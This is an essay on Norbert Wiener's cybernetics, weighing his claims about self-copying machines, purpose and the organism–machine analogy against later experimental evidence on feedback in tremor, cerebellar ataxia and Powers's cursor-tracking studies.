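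Wiener's remedy was for scientists to entertain the forbidden opinion experimentally. They could reject it in the end, but they must not decide to do so beforehand and then pretend to consider it. They had to run a real risk of becoming heretics. This is good advice, but it doesn't support the opinion itself. Darwin's comparison of people with apes shocked his contemporaries and was right, but many other shocking comparisons have been wrong. Each of the three protective beliefs might also be true, whatever people's motives for holding it.

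### A machine that copies itself

Reproduction was an obvious place to look for the qualitative difference between organisms and machines that the 1943 paper had not found. Wiener set out to show that a machine can make another machine in its own image. As he described the common view, God made man in his own image and living beings make offspring in theirs, so people assume that machines cannot do the same.

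Wiener first distinguished two kinds of image. A statue is a pictorial image because it only looks like its original. A circuit printed in metallic ink can also work as the circuit it depicts. Wiener called a copy that does what the original does an operative image, whether or not it looks the same. He then defined a machine as a device that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones. A message is any sequence of quantities that carries a signal, and the output at each moment depends on the input up to that moment. A thermostat turns a sequence of temperatures into a sequence of commands to the furnace. Copying a machine in this sense means reproducing its rule for getting from input to output, but not necessarily its appearance, materials or source of power.

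The next step is to discover the rule without opening the case. Some circuits are linear, meaning that their response to two signals added together is the sum of their responses to each. An engineer can learn everything about such a circuit by feeding in pure oscillations, one frequency after another. Circuits with rectifiers or voltage limiters are not linear, so that test is inadequate for them. For these Wiener used the shot effect, the irregular noise in an electric current caused by electrons arriving at random intervals. Over any stretch of time, the noise has some chance, though usually a tiny one, of matching any given signal as closely as one likes. A full statistical record of the machine's response to noise therefore contains its response to every possible input. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who discussed these matters with Wiener, added the condition that the noise must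 be random in the respects that the machine can detect, since random flashes of light would reveal nothing about a microphone.

Nobody can wait for the noise to imitate every signal in turn, so Wiener needed a shortcut. He called the machine to be copied a black box, because its insides are unknown, and he proposed connecting it to the same noise as a bank of "white boxes", simple devices of known construction. Combined in the right proportions, the white boxes can approximate any stable machine. Their designer also scales them so that the square of each one's output averages 1 when noise is the input, and chooses them so that the product of any two different outputs averages zero. Write the black box's output y as a mixture of the white boxes' outputs:

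y = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

If we multiply both sides by w₂ and average over time, every term on the right vanishes except the one containing w₂ squared, which leaves c₂. Each white box's proportion in the mixture is therefore the average product of its output and the black box's output.

A toy case, much simpler than Wiener's, shows the method at work. Suppose the black box has no memory and answers an input x with 3x + x². Let the noise follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so that x, x², x³ and x⁴ average 0, 1, 0 and 3. Three white boxes that meet the conditions give the outputs 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2. The average products come out as 1, 3 and √2, and mixing the white boxes in those proportions gives

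1 + 3x + √2 · (x² − 1)/√2 = 3x + x²

which is the black box's rule. Wiener's own white boxes also respond to the past of the input, which makes the mathematics a good deal harder.

The averages can set the dials directly, without a person reading a meter and turning them. After a period of noise, the white bank behaves as the black box does, though its insides may be different. The bank can then serve as the original for another bank, and this second copy matches the first in structure as well as behaviour. Each bank also passes on its errors, so if a dial in the toy case settles at 3.1 instead of 3, the next bank inherits 3.1, perhaps with a small error of its own.

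Wiener concluded that his machines allowed for heredity and variation, and so for a kind of evolution by natural selection. But by his own account, natural selection also requires that some variants survive better than others, and nothing in the apparatus makes a bank set at 3.1 more or less likely to leave copies than a bank with another setting.

One could also question whether the black box reproduces at all, since somebody else supplies the noise generator, the white boxes and the multipliers. Wiener could reasonably answer that a gene does not work alone either, because it needs a surrounding medium of suitable molecules, and that a virus needs a host. But a cell's genes include the instructions for the machinery that copies genes, so a dividing cell passes on the means of copying along with everything else. Wiener's black box passes on only its rule, much as photocopying a page produces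 more pages but not another photocopier.

Wiener called his argument an existence proof, which in mathematics means a proof that at least one thing of a certain kind exists. He said that machines could reproduce in other ways, and that biological reproduction "certainly" does not happen in the way he described. The argument succeeds as an existence proof, though it proves less than the word "reproduce" suggests. It shows that one machine can cause unformed apparatus to take on the machine's pattern of action, and that the copy can do the same to further apparatus.

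### What the biochemists said

The philosophers and biochemists objected that the two processes were entirely different. They argued that machines are made of iron and brass, whose fine chemistry has nothing to do with how the machines work, whereas living matter is alive down to its molecules. They added that biologists already knew how living matter multiplies. The two strands of the DNA spiral separate, and each gathers the molecular pieces it needs to rebuild its partner.

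Of the three beliefs behind the taboo, Wiener answered this one best. He agreed that the details differ and that fine structure matters more to the function of living matter than to that of most machines. But he argued that living systems are probably not alive below the molecular level, so "alive in all their parts" cannot be quite right. He added that solid-state devices had weakened the contrast, since a transistor works only because of its fine structure, including traces of impurity in a crystal.

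Wiener also made a more general argument. He granted that claiming an analogy too readily is risky, but thought it "equally dangerous" to dismiss one that nobody has shown to be trivial. He gave no reason for thinking the dangers equal, and they probably are not. Almost any two things resemble each other in some way, and a biologist who had to disprove every suggested resemblance would have little time for other work. His narrower claim, that one cannot say categorically that the two processes have nothing in common, is true, but even a trivial similarity would be enough to make it true.

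Wiener told the biochemists that the template account was incomplete because there had to be some communication between a gene and the loose molecules around it, and he suggested that radiation might carry it. In the 1961 preface he had tentatively proposed that the frequencies of molecular spectra might carry the identity of biological substances. The suggestion did not work out. Molecules jostle at random, those that fit the template stay, and enzymes join them together, without radiation carrying any signal. An analogy can mislead in a particular case and still be worth pursuing, but this was the case in which Wiener had pursued it furthest.

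### Stars, clouds and automata

The belief that physics takes no account of purpose is harder to answer by building something. Wiener had approached it indirectly, through the subject of time, in the opening chapter of *Cybernetics*. He began with a German children's song that asks how many stars are in the sky and how many clouds pass over the world. Astronomers can count stars, but meteorologists cannot count clouds and do not want to, because a cloud has no lasting identity.

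Astronomy and meteorology also differ in their relation to time. In a film of the planets run backwards, the motions still obey Newton's laws, because those laws stay the same when t becomes −t. A film of a thundercloud run backwards looks wrong at once. The solar system consists of a few bodies, far apart, whose positions and speeds astronomers know very well. The atmosphere contains so many particles that all the weather stations on earth would not supply a billionth of the data needed to describe it with Newton's laws. Meteorologists therefore have to work with probabilities, and their predictions become less reliable the further ahead they look.

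The French philosopher Henri Bergson contrasted the reversible time of physics, in which nothing new happens, with the one-way time of evolution and biology, in which there is always something new. Wiener wrote that this contrast was perhaps the central point in the old controversy between vitalists and mechanists. A machine conceived in Newtonian terms is the wrong model for living things if Newtonian physics is unsuited to describing them.

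Wiener replied that both physics and machines had changed since Newton. Physicists had begun to study heat, which involves one-way processes, and then quantum mechanics, in which even complete knowledge of the past yields only probabilities. Even the solar system has one-way processes, because tidal friction slowly alters the lengths of the day and the month. The typical machine was the clock in Newton's age and the steam engine in the nineteenth century, but newer automata, such as thermostats and anti-aircraft controls, receive messages from outside and act on them. These devices have to perform well over the range of signals they are likely to receive, so the theory of their design is statistical, as Wiener had learned from his own predictor. They also have a definite past and future, since their output follows their input.

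Wiener concluded that modern automata share Bergson's one-way time with living things, and that nothing in Bergson's argument prevents the two from working in essentially the same way. He said the vitalists had won in one sense, because even machines now fitted their idea of time. But he called this victory a complete defeat, because the new mechanics was as mechanistic as the old.

This removes one argument for a difference between organisms and automata, but it doesn't show that they are alike, since a thundercloud also exists in one-way time. Wiener also probably didn't give Bergson all he asked for. Wiener reported that Bergson wanted a time in which something new always happens, and a cup of coffee cools irreversibly without producing anything new. Machines that change their rules with experience, which Wiener mentioned, come closer, but their likeness to organisms would then come from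 learning rather than from the direction of time. The chapter gives physicists no reason to take account of purpose, though it removes one of the vitalist's reasons for saying that purpose lies beyond physics.

### Entropy and the word "life"

Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and by the second law of thermodynamics it tends to increase in any isolated system. In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter in the revised version of his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener argued that living things can still become more ordered, as when a seed grows into a tree, because they are not isolated. Trees and people take in energy from outside, and people also take in information through their senses and act on it. He therefore didn't see such growth as evidence that life is something totally new.

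He illustrated the point with Maxwell's thought experiment about a tiny demon that guards the doors of a container of gas. The demon sorts fast molecules from slow ones, so that one side grows hot and the other cold, apparently in violation of the second law. But the demon needs light to see the molecules coming. If the light is in equilibrium with the gas, it arrives evenly from every direction and the demon can't see anything by it. The demon can keep working only if fresh light comes from outside, at a different temperature from the gas. The surface of the earth meets this condition, since it is at 50 or 60 degrees Fahrenheit and receives light from a sun at many thousands of degrees. Order can therefore increase locally even though the system as a whole becomes more disordered.

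Wiener claimed that machines, like living things, can be local pockets of order. He immediately added that he did not "for a moment" mean that the physical, chemical and spiritual processes of life are the same as those of the machines that imitate it, only that both can resist entropy in one place for a time. This qualification was necessary because many other things can do the same. Water becomes more orderly as it gives up heat and freezes, and a refrigerator maintains a temperature difference that would otherwise disappear. Wiener observed that if "life" meant whatever resists entropy, it would include astronomical phenomena that barely resemble life.

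Wiener called "life", "purpose" and "soul" "grossly inadequate to precise scientific thinking". People learned such words from a group of things whose features usually go together, so it is unclear whether they apply to a new thing that has only some of those features. Viruses had already raised this problem, because they persist, multiply and organise, but not in the fully developed way of a cell. Biologists could define "life" broadly enough to include viruses or narrowly enough to exclude them. Wiener thought that whether a machine is alive was the same kind of question, and that for his purposes people were free to answer it as they found convenient.

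"Purpose" is a strange word to find on his list. He and his two co-authors had kept the concept in 1943 because they thought it useful, and within ten pages of condemning the word he wrote that engineers can build purpose into machines. Perhaps he meant, though he did not say so, that the everyday word is inadequate until someone defines it. That would be consistent with the 1943 paper.

Wiener's advice about the word "life" is sound up to a point. Once everybody agrees on which features a virus has, arguing about whether it is alive adds nothing. However, people often use the word to infer further features, and those inferences can be right or wrong. For example, someone who hears that a machine is alive may suppose that it can be hurt. Hans Jonas thought that only living things have needs, and he would have objected that using the word as convenience dictates ignores needs, the one feature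 that matters.

### What Wiener defended

Wiener did not always distinguish three claims: that scientists may compare living beings with machines, that they learn something by doing so, and that living beings and machines are the same kind of thing. The taboo, as he described it, forbids any comparison, so he needed only the first claim to refute it, and on that claim he was plainly right. Even his opponents had to compare the two to say how they differ. Kant arrived at his account of how a tree's parts sustain one another by contrasting the tree with a clock.

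Wiener's case that the comparison is fruitful is more mixed. The suggestion about radiation failed, but the broader idea that a structure can also be a message has done better. Nahas recounts that the biologist Ernst Mayr declared the problem of teleology solved in 1974, because an organism's goal-directedness comes from a program in its genes. Biologists had borrowed the word "program" from computing. It is uncertain how much credit Wiener deserves for this, since Nahas finds that Mayr did not adopt the most distinctive features of the cybernetic account, whatever Mayr himself believed. McCulloch reported that ideas about feedback had guided his own and others' research on how the nervous system controls position and movement, which is closer to what Wiener had in mind.

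Wiener rejected the claim that living beings and machines are the same kind of thing, at least when he addressed it directly. Besides the disclaimers about reproduction and entropy, he listed several differences in *God and Golem, Inc.* A neuron took up about a millionth of the volume of the smallest transistor then available, so an electronic equivalent of the brain would fill a sphere some thirty feet across, or in practice a large building. (Transistors have since become far smaller than neurons.) He thought it more important that the brain can work with vague ideas, as in poems and paintings, which the computers of his day would have to reject as formless. He recommended leaving people and computers the work that each does well.

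Several readers have nevertheless taken him to say more. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in a chapter that Schultz (1999) posted to a mailing list, found it contradictory that Wiener envisioned new ways "to equate humans and machines" while speaking up for humanist values. Nahas counts cybernetics among the attempts to collapse the distinction between organisms and machines, and thinks such attempts have badly distorted the understanding of purpose.

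That charge is false as a description of Wiener's views on bodies, chemistry or reproduction, but it has more force against his view of purpose. The 1943 definition applies to a cat and a torpedo in the same sense, and he did not withdraw it in any of his later disclaimers. A critic such as Nahas can accept Wiener's denial that the processes of life are the same as those of machines, and still object that he left no room for a difference between having a goal and serving one. Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations and become dangerous as a result, but that warning does not provide the distinction either.

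### "As if" and "is"

An early complaint about how cyberneticists talked came from inside the group, which met at ten conferences funded by the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation between 1946 and 1953. McCulloch chaired the conferences, all but the last of which were in New York, and they brought mathematicians and engineers together with physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists. At the first, in March 1946, Wiener spoke on automatic self-regulation and Rosenblueth on purposive behaviour, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*. The participants changed the series' title twice in the first four meetings. In 1949 Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer who had just agreed to edit the proceedings, proposed calling it "cybernetics" after Wiener's book, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

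*A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) notes that only the last five meetings have written proceedings, so it is hard to recover what people said at the early ones. The geneticist Max Delbrück attended the fifth meeting and later called it "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". McCulloch, who viewed the meetings much more favourably, admitted that the group's consensus had never been unanimous. Its members had applied feedback to the stock market, arms races, anthills and the banter that leads to fights between boys, and at one meeting they grew so weary of the subject that they agreed to try to drop it for the rest of the conference.

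Ralph Gerard, a physiologist at the University of Chicago, had been a member from the start. *Ralph Waldo Gerard* (Kety, 1982) linked his career to the rise of the nervous system as a major subject of biological research. At the seventh conference, in March 1950, he presented *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System*. He opened by calling the group the most provocative he belonged to, then complained about it in a passage quoted at length in *the slippery cliff* (McCarty, 2022). Gerard said the members had begun in an "as if" spirit, trying out any idea that might stimulate someone else. Then, rather suddenly, they "began to talk in an 'is' idiom", saying much the same things as before but now as though they were true.

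He gave two reasons to worry. The group's members came from so many fields that they could not tell one another's facts from guesses unless the speaker labelled them. Outsiders, who trusted the group's expertise, might also come away with what he called "a spurious certainty".

Gerard's immediate subject was whether the brain is a digital device. He had said at the first conference that its operations were much more analogue than digital. He does not name anyone he is criticizing in the passage, but McCulloch was an obvious candidate. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch stated, without an "as if", that the nervous system "is par excellence a logical machine".

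Wiener was not consistent about marking which of his claims were suggestions. On reproduction, he separated what he had shown about machines from what he was suggesting about genes as carefully as Gerard could have wished, and his disclaimer about entropy is equally clear. Both texts came after Gerard's complaint, though there is no sign that it prompted them. He was less careful in the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, where he wrote of "those living machines which we call animals", assuming that animals are machines, a question he left open elsewhere. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he said that a checkers program that had beaten its programmer learned by a method "no different in principle" from a person's, but he offered no evidence about how people learn.

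A subtler case comes from *Progress and Entropy*, where Wiener called the nervous system and the automatic machine "fundamentally alike" because both make decisions on the basis of past decisions. This at least specifies how they are alike. But his simplest examples of a decision are a switch that opens or closes and a nerve fibre that carries an impulse or does not, and if that is all a decision is, a great many things make decisions. The word makes the switch sound somewhat like a person choosing. It could well count as one of the "question-begging epithets" he had advised his readers to avoid three pages earlier.

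Wiener's biggest mistake was an idea he said he had only toyed with, that one might conceivably send a human being over a telegraph line. He said this was far beyond anyone's ingenuity, which is enough of a caveat about the engineering. But he also assumed, without saying so, that an operative image can capture a person completely. The noise experiment shows this for a certain class of circuits but provides no evidence about people.

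Gerard asked only that speakers say when they were guessing. By that standard, it is a fact that a torpedo steers by feedback, because engineers built it to do so. The claim that a person also uses feedback to reach for a pencil was a guess until somebody examined how people reach.

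## Evidence from tremor, reaching and tracking

If people guide their hands by feedback, their movements should sometimes fail in the same way that feedback systems do. Engineers already knew the main fault, which they called hunting. When a ship's steering engine corrected the rudder too abruptly and too late, the rudder swung past its mark and then back past it again, further each time, until the mechanism broke down. Wiener and Bigelow wondered whether physicians had seen anything similar in a patient.

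### How delay turns correction into oscillation

A late signal is enough to cause hunting. Suppose a device measures its error at regular intervals and each time corrects in the opposite direction by 1.2 times the error. An error of 10 produces a correction of −12, which leaves an error of −2. The next correction is 2.4, which leaves 0.4. The device overshoots a little each time, but the error soon becomes negligible.

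Now suppose that each measurement arrives one step late, and that the error has stood at 10 for a while before the device starts. The first correction is again −12 and leaves −2. But the second correction also uses the old reading of 10, so the device takes off another 12 and the error becomes −14. The third uses the reading of −2 and adds only 2.4. The errors run

10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1

and the swings keep growing. If eₙ is the error at step n and g is the gain, meaning the size of the correction relative to the error, the rule is

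eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − g eₙ₋₁

Without the delay, the error would die out at any gain between 0 and 2, but the delay lowers the upper limit to 1. At a gain of 1 the device repeats 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 forever, and at 0.5 it overshoots once, modestly, and then settles. Wiener derived the same limit for a slightly different loop that only delays its signal. Reducing the gain or shortening the delay can therefore stop the hunting, but a smaller gain also slows correction.

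How much the delay matters depends on how fast the corrections take effect. A heater with a gain of 99 can hold a room steady as long as the thermometer responds much faster than the room warms. An arm moves much faster than a room warms, so the time nerves take to carry signals matters more.

In the example, each full swing takes about six steps, and starting from an error of 20 would double every number without changing the timing. Someone who knows a loop's gain and delay can therefore predict how fast it will hunt.

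### The question to Rosenblueth

Wiener described picking up a pencil as a process in which the distance still to go shrinks at every stage. The nervous system therefore needs continual information about that distance. Some comes from the eyes, but more usually comes from proprioception, the sense provided by organs in the muscles, tendons and joints. On this account, movement should fail differently when the information is missing than when the response to it is excessive.

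Neurologists knew the first kind of failure from tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that damages the part of the spinal cord that receives these signals. The patient's muscles are strong, but he watches his legs as he walks, throwing each one out with a kick, and he cannot stand blindfolded. Sight partly replaces the missing sense, much as one would expect if walking depends on feedback.

Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was any condition in which a patient trying to do something like pick up a pencil overshoots and goes into an uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. A patient with this tremor looks well enough sitting in a chair. When offered a cigarette, he swings his hand past it, then past it the other way, and so on. If he tries to drink a glass of water, the swings grow as the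 glass nears his mouth, and he spills it.

Struck by the likeness between this patient and an overcorrecting machine, Rosenblueth and colleagues hypothesized that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener thought, a little more specifically, that the cerebellum probably adjusts how strongly the muscles respond to signals from the limbs. In the example above, the cerebellum would set the gain, and injury to it would leave the gain wrong.

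He also distinguished purpose tremor from the tremor of Parkinson's disease, which typically appears at rest and often eases when the patient does something. He noted that some surgeons with Parkinson's disease still operated quite efficiently. A tremor that appears only during voluntary acts is easier to attribute to whatever guides those acts.

Wiener called Rosenblueth's answer a "most significant confirmation" of their hypothesis. It does give the hypothesis some support, since Wiener and Bigelow had worked out from engineering what the disorder should look like before they heard of it. But neurologists have described many movement disorders, so there was a fair chance that one of them would match the predicted symptom. A resemblance to hunting also doesn't identify the cause. A hand could shake because some group of brain cells fires rhythmically, regardless of the signals returning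 from the arm. Distinguishing between these explanations requires interfering with the feedback loop, or at least measuring its parts.

### Circling larvae and beating muscles

Biologists had been interfering with feedback loops in simpler animals for some time. Staddon's textbook chapter *Direct Orientation and Feedback* describes animals that steer towards or away from light by turning until both eyes receive the same amount. Holt had imagined a similar swimming creature in 1915. A pill-bug halfway between two equally bright lamps will often walk between them instead of going to either one.

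Staddon models the behaviour by making the speed of turning proportional to the difference in light between the eyes. In a normal animal, turning removes the difference, which stops the turning. An animal with one eye blinded, under a lamp directly overhead, cannot remove the difference by turning, so the model predicts that it will never stop. Moth larvae in these conditions do go round in circles. When experimenters damaged such animals' legs instead of blinding an eye, the animals turned more slowly but still ended up facing the right way. A feedback loop explains both results, because damaged legs only slow the difference's fall to zero, while the blinded eye keeps it from ever reaching zero.

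In the summer of 1946, Rosenblueth and Wiener tried a more quantitative experiment with cats in Mexico, as Wiener reports in *Cybernetics*. They disconnected the higher parts of the brain under ether and later cut the spinal cord at chest level. They then freed one end of a large thigh muscle and attached it to a lever under a known tension. With enough load, and often with strychnine to strengthen the reflexes, a single tap made the muscle contract and relax repeatedly, which physiologists call clonus. They suspected that it was hunting in a circuit that runs from the spinal cord to the muscle and back through the muscle's sense organs.

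They therefore measured how single pulses pass through the parts of the circuit, and used engineers' methods for servomechanisms to calculate that the whole circuit should hunt at about 13.9 beats a second. The muscles actually beat 7 to 30 times a second, usually 12 to 17. Changing the load altered the rate less than they had expected, which suggests that the circuit sets the rate more than the mechanics of the muscle and lever do. If the mechanics mainly set it, a heavier load would slow the beat markedly, as it does for a weight bouncing on a spring.

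The match between the calculated and observed figures is better evidence than the resemblance between a patient and a steering engine, because the calculation could easily have come out at 3 or 100. It is still rough evidence, because a single predicted figure does not explain why some muscles beat four times as fast as others, and the equations fit the circuit only after the two men measured nerve activity by the logarithm of the number of impulses. Wiener called the agreement excellent, but he also said that the work was too hurried to publish without repeating it, and that repeating it might refute the result.

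The cats pose another problem for the 1943 definition. Their spinal cords had been cut, so the brain could not send instructions to the leg, and the cat was not trying to do anything with it. The circuit still had what feedback needs: a sensor, a muscle and a path between them. If purpose in voluntary movement involves more than such a circuit, experiments on clonus cannot reveal it.

### What cerebellar patients can still do

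Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020) tested the hypothesis about the cerebellum more directly in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged*, by measuring how well patients use visual feedback. Eleven patients and eleven people of similar age each sat with one arm in a robotic frame that let only the elbow move. A screen hid the arm and showed the fingertip's position as a white dot, which participants tried to keep on a green dot that moved back and forth. The green dot's motion combined 15 regular oscillations at different frequencies, which made it very hard to anticipate.

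In some trials, the experimenters made the white dot move 35 per cent further than the hand, or 35 per cent less far, without telling the subjects. Both groups made smaller movements when the dot exaggerated them and larger ones when it shrank them, though neither group compensated fully. With the exaggerated dot, they typically adjusted as if for an increase of about 20 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly, but with eleven people in each, a small difference could have gone undetected. The patients were plainly using feedback, since anyone who ignored the dot would have gone on moving as before.

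Zimmet and colleagues fitted many versions of a simple feedback model to the movements and kept the four that best combined accuracy, consistency and simplicity. In all four, the gain was the same for patients and controls, but the signal about one's own movement was delayed by 141 to 183 milliseconds for patients and not at all for controls.

Everyone's nerves take time to carry signals, so the healthy subjects must have been compensating for the delay. The device in the earlier example could do this by keeping a record of its last correction. It receives the late reading of 10, but it has already made a correction of −12, so it can calculate that the error is now −2. It adds 2.4 and arrives at 0.4, just as it would without any delay. Engineers call a controller of this kind a Smith predictor. It needs an accurate model of what its own corrections do. If the load were heavier than the one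 in the model, and each correction had only three quarters of its expected effect, the true error after the first step would be 1, but the device would calculate −2 and push the wrong way.

Zimmet and colleagues suggest that a healthy cerebellum does something similar for the arm. On this view, the patients have lost the ability to compensate for a delay that everybody has. A further experiment fits this account. When the green dot followed a single regular oscillation, healthy subjects tracked it with little or no lag, while the patients fell further behind as it went faster. Ten of the eleven controls did better than the patient of similar age. However, the dot's motion was predictable, so the patients' lag could reflect trouble predicting either their own arm or the dot.

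The researchers also tried to help twelve patients, who made simple reaches of 30 degrees while the computer shifted the white dot by an amount that depended on the arm's acceleration. With a setting chosen for each patient, both those who usually overshot and those who usually fell short stopped nearer the target, though some oscillation around it remained.

This part of the disorder, which interested Wiener most, is still rather hard to explain with the fitted models. In a loop where the speed of the hand is proportional to the error, the swings grow only if the gain (per second) multiplied by the delay (in seconds) is more than π/2, or about 1.57. In the four models, this product is between about 0.38 and 0.48 for patients, so the hand would hardly overshoot. Perhaps patients use a much higher gain when they reach for a glass than when they follow an unpredictable dot, but the tracking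 data can't show whether they do.

A later study from the same laboratory complicates this account. For *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) sent virtual-reality equipment to the homes of 17 people with ataxia, the loss of coordination that cerebellar damage causes, and 18 people without it. The subjects made free movements of the whole arm to keep a cursor on a moving target. The computer also jittered the cursor at random, independently of the target. Responses to the jitter showed how people corrected errors they had not caused. After accounting for those corrections, the experimenters estimated feedforward control, the part of the movement that depends only on the target's motion and not on errors in following it.

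The feedback delay was 144 milliseconds with ataxia and 123 without, a much smaller difference than in 2020. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a healthy person can predict the effect of moving an arm but not a random jitter. The feedforward delay differed more, at 245 milliseconds with ataxia and 185 without. The ataxia group also had a lower feedback gain, 1.0 compared with 1.3.

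The gain was lower in the ataxia group, although one might gather from Wiener that the cerebellum sets the gain and that damage leaves it too high. Cao and colleagues think the lower gain may be a precaution. When they simulated the ataxia group's tracking with the healthy gain, it became slightly worse and the loop moved closer to instability. They also found no clear sign that the patients had an inaccurate model of their own arms, which was one of the explanations being considered in 2020. They suspect that the feedforward and feedback parts of a movement are poorly timed relative to each other, but they have yet to test this by simulation.

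The 1943 hypothesis has held up better in outline than in detail. Researchers still treat the tremor as a fault in a control loop, and delay is still central to their explanations. But patients with a damaged cerebellum can correct errors by feedback, so the cerebellum is not simply where feedback control happens. It seems to contribute more to prediction and timing. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not apply their idea of prediction to the position of a person's own hand.

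### A cursor and a hidden disturbance

In Powers (1978), *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the subjects were healthy and the task was easier. A practised subject held a stick that moved a short bar of light up and down a screen. The instruction was to keep the bar level with a row of dots. A computer added a smoothly varying random number to the effect of the stick, so that

position of the bar = position of the stick + disturbance

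The subject could see the disturbance only through its effect on the bar. Over a run of about a minute, the bar normally stayed within about 2 per cent of full scale of its mark, and the stick's movement was a nearly perfect mirror image of the disturbance. In absolute value, the correlation between stick and disturbance was normally above .99, while the bar's correlation with either was normally below .1.

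Powers thought these figures discredited a psychology that looks for stimuli that cause responses. The subject could only have been responding to the bar, yet the bar's position hardly correlates with what the subject did, while the disturbance, which the subject never saw, correlates almost perfectly. An experimenter who relied on the usual statistics would therefore reject the real stimulus and choose the disturbance.

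The puzzle is real, but less destructive than he believed. He noted that the data suggest a controller whose output is proportional to the running total of the error, like the heater with integral control described earlier. The size of the error then determines how fast the stick moves, not where it is. When the disturbance reaches a peak, the stick stops briefly at its opposite extreme and the bar is near its mark. The bar strays furthest when the disturbance is changing fastest, in one direction as the disturbance rises and in the other as it falls. Over a long run these deviations cancel, so the correlation between the bar and the position of the stick is near zero. A psychologist who compared the bar with the speed of the stick could well have found the missing relation. Psychologists therefore have to know about the loop to choose the right comparison, but this doesn't mean that the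 basis of experimental psychology has broken down.

In another experiment, which is harder to answer, Powers altered the connection between stick and bar so that equal movements of the stick no longer had equal effects. Most subjects noticed nothing and held the bar as steadily as before. But the curve relating the disturbance to the stick's movement changed to the shape one would calculate from the new connection alone. An experimenter who treated the disturbance as a stimulus and the stick's movement as a response would have mistaken this property of the apparatus for a law of human behaviour.

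High gain and delay are compatible if the correction is gradual, which is how Powers explained the subjects' success. He estimated that they corrected with a gain of at least 30, high enough to make a delayed loop unstable if each correction were made all at once. For example, if a disturbance of 10 pushes the bar to 10 and the stick goes at once to −30 times the bar's position, the stick moves to −300. That puts the bar at −290, and the next correction makes the error larger. If the stick instead goes only one thirty-first of that distance, it moves to −9.68 and the bar comes to rest at 0.32. The next calculation then leaves the stick where it is.

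Gradual correction works only against gradual disturbances. Powers kept the disturbances in his experiments below about 0.2 cycles a second, and his correlations depend on that. Cao and colleagues did not set out to test Powers, but the random jitter they added to their cursor created a similar task with faster disturbances. Both their healthy subjects and their patients cancelled the slow components of the jitter well, but not the fast ones. This supports Powers's basic finding for slow disturbances and shows that it does not extend to fast ones.

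### Finding out what a system controls

An observer cannot tell what somebody is moving a stick for just by watching the movement, so Powers proposed what he called the test for the controlled quantity. The experimenter guesses which variable the person is controlling and disturbs it. The experimenter then calculates how much the variable should fluctuate if the person's movements were unrelated to the disturbance. If the disturbance and the stick each have a variance of 100, for instance, their sum should have a variance of about 200. A measured variance of 4 would mean that the movements were cancelling the disturbance. If the measured variance is close to 200, the guess was wrong and the experimenter tries another variable. Finally, the experimenter blocks the person's view of the variable, which should make control fail.

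Powers tried this with four bars side by side, each with its own random disturbance. One stick moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. Subjects could pick any bar and hold it steady while the other three wandered. The test identified the chosen bar, and covering that bar with cardboard destroyed the subject's control, while covering the others made no difference. He then asked subjects to hold constant something other than the position of a single bar. Most were baffled at first, but with some hints they found they could keep two bars level with each other while both drifted up and down, or keep three bars in a straight line. He counted 16 such possibilities, none of them favoured by the apparatus, and a person could control only one at a time.

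The test meets the objection that the 1943 definition lets an observer find goals anywhere, because an observer who says that the subject is holding the second bar steady can turn out to be wrong. However, experimenters can only test variables they have thought of, and if two variables always move together, they cannot tell which one the subject controls until they find a way to disturb them separately.

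Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that press a lever for food. If a rat keeps its supply at two pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, it will press 20 times a minute. If each pellet takes 20 presses, it should press 40 times a minute. If each takes 10 but the rat also gets one free pellet a minute, it should drop to 10 presses a minute, and with two free pellets it should stop. Powers cited earlier work that agreed with these trends, but conceded that the effort of pressing would upset the calculation when each pellet took an extreme number of presses. If food simply strengthened the habit of pressing, it would be odd for a rat to press more when each press brought less food.

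In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin (2013) defends and extends Powers's approach. He argues that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control what they sense, and he rejects the popular theory that the brain calculates the right movement in advance. To do this, the brain would need to know the mass of every arm segment, the properties of the muscles and much else, and it still could not foresee a gust of wind. A feedback system needs none of this because it only has to sense the error.

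That is a strong argument against relying on calculation alone. The evidence from patients doesn't support rejecting prediction altogether, because people who predict poorly do have trouble steering their arms by late signals. A praying mantis, like the snake in the 1943 paper, strikes without feedback, though Staddon notes that it first uses visual feedback to line itself up with its prey. If the aim is off, the strike misses by the same amount every time and never improves. Pianists play fast runs in a similar way, though they can hear a mistake and adjust a few notes later. Feedback and prediction are better seen as parts of one system than as rival theories.

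The larger disagreement is over the word "purpose". Powers wrote that purpose is another name for the reference signal an organism sets inside itself. His experiments give good evidence that people control particular variables and can switch between them, but they do not show that controlling a variable is all there is to having a purpose. A patient with purpose tremor means to drink the water even as he spills it, and a subject may care about keeping the bar level only because an experimenter asked him to.

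A household thermostat would pass the test too, with room temperature as the controlled quantity. Yin accepts this and calls the thermostat a teleological machine. For him, the chief difference between a thermostat and an organism is that the user sets the thermostat's reference signal, whereas an organism's reference signals are its own. The test cannot detect that difference. Powers's subjects held the bar where he told them to in one experiment and at a position they chose in another, and the results were the same apart from the position.

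## What the cyberneticists' machines did

Powers had to infer how his subjects controlled the bar. Several cyberneticists had already taken the opposite approach, building devices whose every part they knew and seeing how much of an animal's behaviour the devices could reproduce. If a few valves and magnets can do something that people had taken for a sign of life or mind, then that behaviour alone does not prove that either is present. The argument does not show that animals produce the behaviour in the same way. It also depends on the machine having done what its maker reported, which historians have found reasons to doubt in some cases.

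### Ashby's homeostat

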